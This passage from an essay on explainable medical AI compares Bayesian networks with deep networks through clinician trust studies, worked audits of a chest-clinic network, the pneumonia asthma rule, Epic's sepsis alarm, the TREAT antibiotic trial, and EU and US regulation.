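A doctor looking at a heat map has to work out why the highlighted area matters. If the model misjudged how age affects the chance of pneumonia, a Bayesian network would show an arrow from age to pneumonia with implausible conditional probabilities. Doctors might recognise the fault more easily in this form, but nobody seems to have repeated the heat-map experiment with a Bayesian network.

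### Mixed results for skin disease

In some of the more encouraging experiments, dermatologists received explanations that named and located the features they themselves use to diagnose melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that such explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, without making those diagnoses more accurate. This is a poor result for safety, because a confident doctor sees less reason to ask for a second opinion.

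A later experiment did find a gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a mean balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the melanomas correctly identified and the harmless moles correctly identified. But only 34 of the dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 showed no change.

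*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with the public. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and primary care physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. They saw a prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a language model's explanation. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

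All the explanations made lay people more accurate, but HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) attributes this largely to deference to the AI. The language model's explanations raised lay people's confidence even when the model was wrong. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This is the persuasive effect in the formula, which raises accuracy only because the model is usually right.

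The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the lay people did, and performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. This last finding doesn't contradict the result for dermatologists, because the participants, tasks and explanations all differed. Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference between physicians and lay people either, since a list of possible diagnoses gives more room for independent thought than a yes-or-no question about a mole.

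Xu and colleagues found that both groups did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion first. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before the software displays anything, whether it uses a deep network or a graph. Kyrimi and colleagues used this order in their study, but the clinicians in Pavia saw the predictions without first recording a decision.

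### When clinicians ignore good advice

Underreliance on AI can do more harm than overreliance, though it gets less attention. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024; since published in The Lancet Digital Health) tested 125 doctors and trainees on 50 head CT scans, some showing bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, adds that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

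At that rate, the advice was right for 40 scans and wrong for ten. Rejecting a fifth of the right advice would lead to eight errors, while accepting a fifth of the wrong advice would lead to two. When the two are equally common, underreliance causes more errors than overreliance because there is more right advice to reject. Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance did lower performance more, and that it was associated with high uncertainty.

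The marks on the scans reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly for difficult cases with bleeding. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who was right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. Some of that gain comes from the advice rather than the marks, and the figure excludes cases where the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues conclude that hospitals need more than current explanations to remedy underreliance.

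*Calibrating Reliance* found the same imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, including knee MRI and heart traces. The participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, which raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common and more consequential than following bad advice. Asking doctors to decide first may protect them from bad advice but make them less willing to accept good advice.

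These results are the best experimental support for the claim that explanations improve trust, but they support explanations that clinicians can check for themselves. A mark on a scan shows a radiologist where to look for blood. The features that helped the dermatologists work similarly. A Bayesian network sometimes offers something comparable. The trauma network's explanation described a badly injured patient with normal circulation, which a doctor can check at the bedside. A doctor can't check a table entry or a distant arrow in the network by examining the patient.

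### The model's record on similar patients

Clinicians might judge better when to trust a model if they knew when it tends to fail. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 participants, whom it does not describe as clinicians. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Information about how the AI had performed on similar past cases did improve them, and was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

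The participants made these better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. If the result holds for clinicians, it weakens the part of the argument for graphs that links trust to reasons. A hospital could compile such a record for a deep network without knowing the network's reasons. The record would be similar to the comparison with past patients that most of the Dutch clinicians wanted.

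Such a record has limits too. Someone must decide which past patients count as similar, and for an unusual patient there may be too few similar ones. The record also can't reveal a fault that affects all the recorded cases. For example, if every past X-ray with a side marker came from the same hospital, a model that relied on the marker would have an excellent record.

### Whether the display is to blame

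Supporters of graphs can reply that the Pavia ratings reflect poor displays and brief training. The clinicians learned about all three methods from a recorded video, and Bergomi and colleagues suggest that inadequate instruction may explain the network's low scores. SHAP had an advantage because it looked like an ordinary bar chart. In the trauma study, the clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, but one asked for colour coding that they could use "in the heat of battle".

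There is good evidence that presentation matters. The explanations designed by Nyberg and colleagues greatly improved people's answers about networks they could barely use before. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for language models in radiology, according to a summary titled *llm reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. Radiologists made the best diagnoses and relied on the model more appropriately when it gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format for doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The explanation doctors find natural is not always the one that helps them most, so the Pavia clinicians' preference for SHAP is a weak reason to choose it over a graph.

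However, the reply explains only the low ratings and gives no evidence that a well-displayed graph would help clinicians reject wrong predictions. A hospital also has to count training time when it compares a graph with a simpler model, such as a short decision tree. Doctors might need an hour of instruction to use a graph that they will consult for 20 seconds per patient.

A more serious objection is that the experiments have not tested graphs under conditions that would show their strengths. Many of the Pavia patients may have been borderline cases, and a model can be wrong about such a patient without anything in its graph looking odd. A graph should help most when a prediction depends on a visible mistake, such as the assumption, in a network built by a language model, that 90.4% of pneumonia patients cough up blood. Researchers could plant such mistakes in a network, as Jabbour and colleagues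 did with their models, and compare clinicians who see the graph with clinicians who see only the prediction.

That experiment would have to be much larger than the existing studies of Bayesian networks. If clinicians rejected 30% of wrong predictions without the graph and 45% with it, researchers would need about 160 judgements of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each clinician made several judgements. The Pavia study had 50 such judgements in total, and the trauma study had none.

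## Auditing, correcting and regulating the model

A clinician uses a model for one patient at a time and often has less than a minute to consider it. An audit is a systematic check of a model by inspecting how it works, testing its behaviour or monitoring it in use. It can take weeks and involve statisticians and engineers. A graph that is too slow to read at the bedside might still be worth having if it led to better audits. The premise that checkable reasons lead to better-placed trust and better oversight covers audits as well as bedside use.

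### Auditing the chest clinic network

An auditor of the chest clinic network would probably start with its eight arrows, asking where each came from and what evidence supports it. The missing arrows need the same attention, because each is also an assumption. Eight nodes form 28 pairs, so 20 pairs have no arrow. A chest physician could go through those in an afternoon, but the spinal network of Hill and colleagues has 38 variables and therefore 703 pairs.

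The auditor then compares the numbers in the tables with published rates or the clinic's own records. This comparison is easy to get wrong because a study may report how many people who cough up blood have pneumonia, whereas the auditor needs the share of pneumonia patients who cough up blood. Rates for the general population are also unsuitable, as Thatcher pointed out.

Few clinics can check every number thoroughly, so the auditor needs to know which ones most affect the results. The auditor can find out by changing one entry at a time and recalculating. The table shows how these changes affect the risk of lung cancer after an abnormal X-ray, which is 48.9% with the published numbers.

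| Entry | Published | Doubled | New risk of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer in smokers | 10% | 20% | 65.8% |
| Abnormal X-ray with neither disease | 5% | 10% | 34.3% |
| Tuberculosis without travel | 1% | 2% | 45.3% |
| Lung cancer in non-smokers | 1% | 2% | 51.2% |
| Tuberculosis after travel | 5% | 10% | 48.7% |
| Bronchitis in non-smokers | 30% | 60% | 48.9% |

For this prediction, the auditor should spend most of the time on the first two rows and can ignore the last one.

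The auditor can also work out how wrong an entry would have to be to change a decision. If one entry *t* varies and the others stay fixed, every prediction has the form (*a* + *bt*) / (*c* + *dt*). For the share of abnormal X-rays among patients with neither disease,

risk of lung cancer = 0.0539 / (0.0635 + 0.935*t*)

Suppose the clinic offers a biopsy when the risk is above 40%. The risk falls to 40% when *t* rises to 7.6%, so the auditor only needs to know whether the true rate is above or below 7.6%. If 60 of 600 patients with neither disease had abnormal X-rays, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 12.7%. The published 5% would then be too low for this clinic, and the error would affect who gets a biopsy.

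The auditor repairs the network by replacing 5% with 10% in one table. The change cannot affect the probability of any disease in a patient who has had no X-ray, so the auditor knows in advance to recheck only the predictions for patients who have had one.

But correcting one table can make predictions worse if another is wrong. Suppose the table for lung cancer is also wrong, and the true rate in smokers is 20%. With both tables corrected, the risk after an abnormal X-ray is 51.3%. The original network's estimate of 48.9% was close because its two errors cancelled out. Correcting only the X-ray table lowers the estimate to 34.3%. So even an auditor who reads every table has to compare the network's predictions with patients' actual outcomes.

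### Auditing a deep network

A deep network that reads X-rays has no probability tables to inspect, so an auditor mostly has to test it. Ko (2026), in the essay *From principles to practice*, lists what hospitals should control in a predictive model, including the outcome and how far ahead the model predicts it, calibration, alarm thresholds, validation on outside data, the number of alerts that staff receive, and drift, the gradual change in a model's performance as patients or equipment change. A hospital can check all of these without examining the model's weights.

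External validation means running the network on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. If accuracy drops there, the auditor can look for the cause by altering the inputs. For example, once someone suspects that the letter R is the cause, covering it is a good test.

Subgroup tests compare the network's performance across groups of patients, such as men and women or different age groups. These tests often need more data than a hospital has. Suppose a network detects 90% of pneumonia cases overall, but only 42 of 50 cases in one ethnic group. That is 84%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 92%, so the network could be much worse for this group or just as good. Testing many groups also turns up some differences that are due to chance.

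The main way to correct the network is to retrain it, perhaps on images with the markers covered. Retraining can change all the weights, so the new network may behave differently for patients the original fault never affected. The auditor therefore has to repeat the tests, including those the old network passed.

Both kinds of model are hard to monitor, because a useful model changes the outcomes that the hospital records. Suppose an alarm goes off for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff respond and prevent half of those deteriorations, the records will show only 20, and the alarm will look half as accurate as it was. A model retrained on those records could underestimate the risk to similar patients.

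### The asthma rule

The best-known example of this problem comes from the 1990s, when American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. However, a method that produced readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. The patients with asthma had done well because doctors treated them aggressively. The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem, but they decided against using the neural network on patients because they worried about what else it had learned.

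Rich Caruana and colleagues tell this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), where they return to pneumonia with a newer type of readable model. It isn't a Bayesian network. It adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

log of the odds of death = constant + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

A doctor can view each *fⱼ* as a curve that shows, for example, how risk changes with age. On records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma rule appeared again, along with similar rules for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

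An expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it and retraining may not be enough, because a related input, such as chronic lung disease, could take over part of its effect. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, explain why nobody can judge a weight in isolation. In an example they borrow, a model predicts house prices from floor area and the number of rooms. The weight for rooms can be negative, because buyers choosing between two houses of the same size may prefer the one with fewer, larger rooms. An odd-looking weight is therefore not always a mistake, and it took knowledge of hospital care to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous.

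External validation would probably have missed this fault. The records already came from 78 hospitals, and another hospital would presumably have given asthma patients the same extra care, so the model would have predicted their risk of death accurately there too.

Even so, the case is weaker evidence against opaque models than people often assume, because a neural network trained on these records also has named inputs. An auditor could change asthma from "no" to "yes" for every patient and see the predicted risk fall, then do the same for the other 45 inputs. Testing every pair of inputs would mean 1,035 combinations, which is still feasible for a computer. Someone with the same medical knowledge would then have to interpret the results. The readable model makes this easier, but it is essential only when the auditor has no list of meaningful inputs to change, as with an X-ray, and in that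 case a graph has to be combined with a deep network anyway.

### The sepsis alarm

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that warned staff about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of how well it performed. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

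| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis, and 88% of the stays with an alert involved no sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so doctors probably already suspected sepsis in most of the others without the alert.

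Wong and colleagues did not need to know how Epic's sepsis model worked to find that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can normally read, but hospitals couldn't check the reasons for its predictions because Epic kept the details secret. Publishing the formula would have removed that obstacle, though no one could have told from the weights alone that the model would miss so many cases.

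Later work, again from outside, came closer to explaining why. Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. This suggests that its predictions partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model and advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

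The asthma rule was a bad reason for a prediction, but the model predicted well, so someone had to inspect what it had learned to find the fault. Comparing the sepsis model's predictions with outcomes was enough to show that it predicted badly. A hospital can't know beforehand which kind of fault its model has, and comparing predictions with outcomes is useful for every model, including a probabilistic graph.

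### An antibiotic adviser on the wards

At least one Bayesian network, TREAT, has gone through a large randomised trial. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. TREAT, which its developers call a causal probabilistic network, uses the patient's findings to estimate where the infection is, which bacteria are likely and which drugs would work. It then weighs each drug's expected benefit against its side effects, cost and risk of encouraging resistance. The developers could adapt it to a new hospital by entering local figures, such as how often bacteria there resist each drug.

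Mical Paul, Steen Andreassen and colleagues tested TREAT in Israel, Germany and Italy, and published the results as *Improving empirical antibiotic treatment using TREAT* (2006). They first compared its advice with doctors' prescriptions for 1,203 patients, without influencing treatment. Among patients whose bacteria the laboratory later identified, TREAT chose a drug that worked against those bacteria in 70% of cases, compared with 57% for the doctors.

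The researchers then randomised whole wards, with 2,326 patients in total, because a doctor who sees the advice for one patient may apply it to the next. Among patients with an identified bacterium, 73% received appropriate treatment on the wards assigned to TREAT and 64% on the others, or about one more patient in every 11. After adjusting for hospital and ward, the odds ratio was 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 2.11. From a baseline of 64%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 65% to 79%, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Hospital stays were also shorter and antibiotic costs lower on the TREAT wards.

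This is much better evidence of a clinical benefit than Feng found for any multimodal model. But the other wards had no computer advice, so the trial shows that good advice helped but not whether its being readable made a difference. A deep network that recommended the same drugs might have done as well.

### Why few graphs reach clinics

TREAT is unusual among Bayesian networks in health care. Kyrimi and colleagues reviewed the field, starting with 3,810 papers and examining 123 from 2012 to 2018 in detail. They found no evidence that clinics were using any of the networks. Three papers included a small study of whether the network might affect decisions, and none reported a trial of its actual effect on care.

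Kyrimi and colleagues give several reasons. Many networks had acceptable accuracy on the developers' own data, but only 5% of the papers showed that the network worked on other data. Few papers described an interface that a doctor could use, and only one team had evaluated its interface. (The review gives the share of papers describing an interface as less than 1%, but it cites six examples, which would be about 5%.) Kyrimi and colleagues also noticed that computer scientists tended to explain their methods and neglect the clinical benefit, while clinicians described the medical problem and left the model vague. Papers by mixed teams were the most complete.

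Of the 123 papers in the review, 47% did not show the complete graph, 73% gave no probability tables, and only seven gave all of them. The networks may be readable in principle, but outside auditors cannot check arrows or tables that were not published, just as they cannot inspect the workings of Epic's sepsis model.

These findings may understate how many networks clinics use. The review excluded TREAT's trial because of its date, and Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use networks without describing them in journals. They mention Babylon as a likely example. The reasons they give would also apply to a deep network without external validation or a usable interface.

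### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment, and the rules apply even if its model is a readable Bayesian network.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A system without that ability therefore does not seem to break the rule. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for their own overreliance and overrule it. They can use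 interpretation tools, among other things. A deep network with a good manual and well-designed controls could probably satisfy both articles.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A woman whose surgeon relies on a model of ovarian cancer would therefore normally have no such right under the Act. Even where the right applies, the hospital has to explain the decision but need not use an interpretable model.

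Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for systems in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
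| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment did not change Article 86 or its starting date of August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems start later, so patients probably can't rely on the right before December 2027.

A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk rules begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for some public hospitals, must still comply by 2030. The exemption could discourage repairs. Correcting one number in a table would probably not count as a significant design change, but rebuilding a network to remove a shortcut might, and the manufacturer would then have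 to meet all the new requirements.

The Commission can limit duplicate requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, only where device law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. Until it specifies the limits, nobody can say exactly which transparency duties will apply to medical devices in 2028.

Testing a model for racial bias requires data on patients' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects strictly. The European Union now allows developers and hospitals to use such data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete them after correcting the bias. Hospitals are allowed, but not required, to run the test on this basis. Developers and hospitals must also support their staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular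 level, so a hospital could buy a probabilistic graph that its doctors never learn to read.

### The dispute over medical devices

A separate reform may take medical devices out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify device law and change the AI Act's list of product laws. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* that devices would move from Section A of that list to Section B. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to products in Section B.

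Legislators considered a similar move during the negotiations over the 2026 amendment. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The industry group MedTech Europe wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, and in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) it was disappointed that the final deal exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. The amendment moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If medical devices were moved as well, the loss of protection for patients would depend mainly on whether device law gained equivalent requirements.

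The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a dual arrangement in which manufacturers must currently follow both laws, though the device reform could still end it. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warned against that change in the press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Parliament's health committee has since approved a version of the reform that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. As of early December, medical devices remain in Section A.

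### What American law requires

American law gives developers a reason to make software readable, but it doesn't require them to. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records;
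- it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A deep network that reads X-rays fails the first condition, however good its explanations are, and so does XpertCausal, the graph that relies on a deep network to find concepts in X-rays. A Bayesian network that uses findings typed in by a doctor is more likely to meet it. The last condition resembles the premise that clinicians should be able to check a model's reasons, but software that fails this condition can still be sold as a medical device if it meets the FDA's requirements. The FDA has cleared many deep networks for reading images.

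The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The agency recommends telling clinicians, in plain language, what the software is for, how its method works, what data it was developed on and how well it did in tests. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency has taken the view that software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review test, because clinicians have no time to review its basis. A probabilistic graph used for sepsis in intensive care might therefore count as a device even if a doctor could follow its reasoning.

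A separate rule covers predictive models supplied with certified health-record software. The federal health technology office adopted it in January 2024, with a deadline at the start of 2025. It required 31 kinds of information about each model, including its intended use, training data, fairness tests and performance on outside data. This information resembles what the Dutch clinicians wanted to know about a model, and a developer could supply all of it for a deep network. In December 2025, the office proposed removing these requirements. The certification rules do not require an interpretable model either way.

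US regulation complicates the case for graphs, because a probabilistic graph that clinicians can review may reach hospitals without any FDA check of its accuracy, while a deep network that reads scans needs one. Epic's sepsis model was of a readable type and still missed two-thirds of cases, so a hospital that buys an exempt graph should test it on its own patients before using it.
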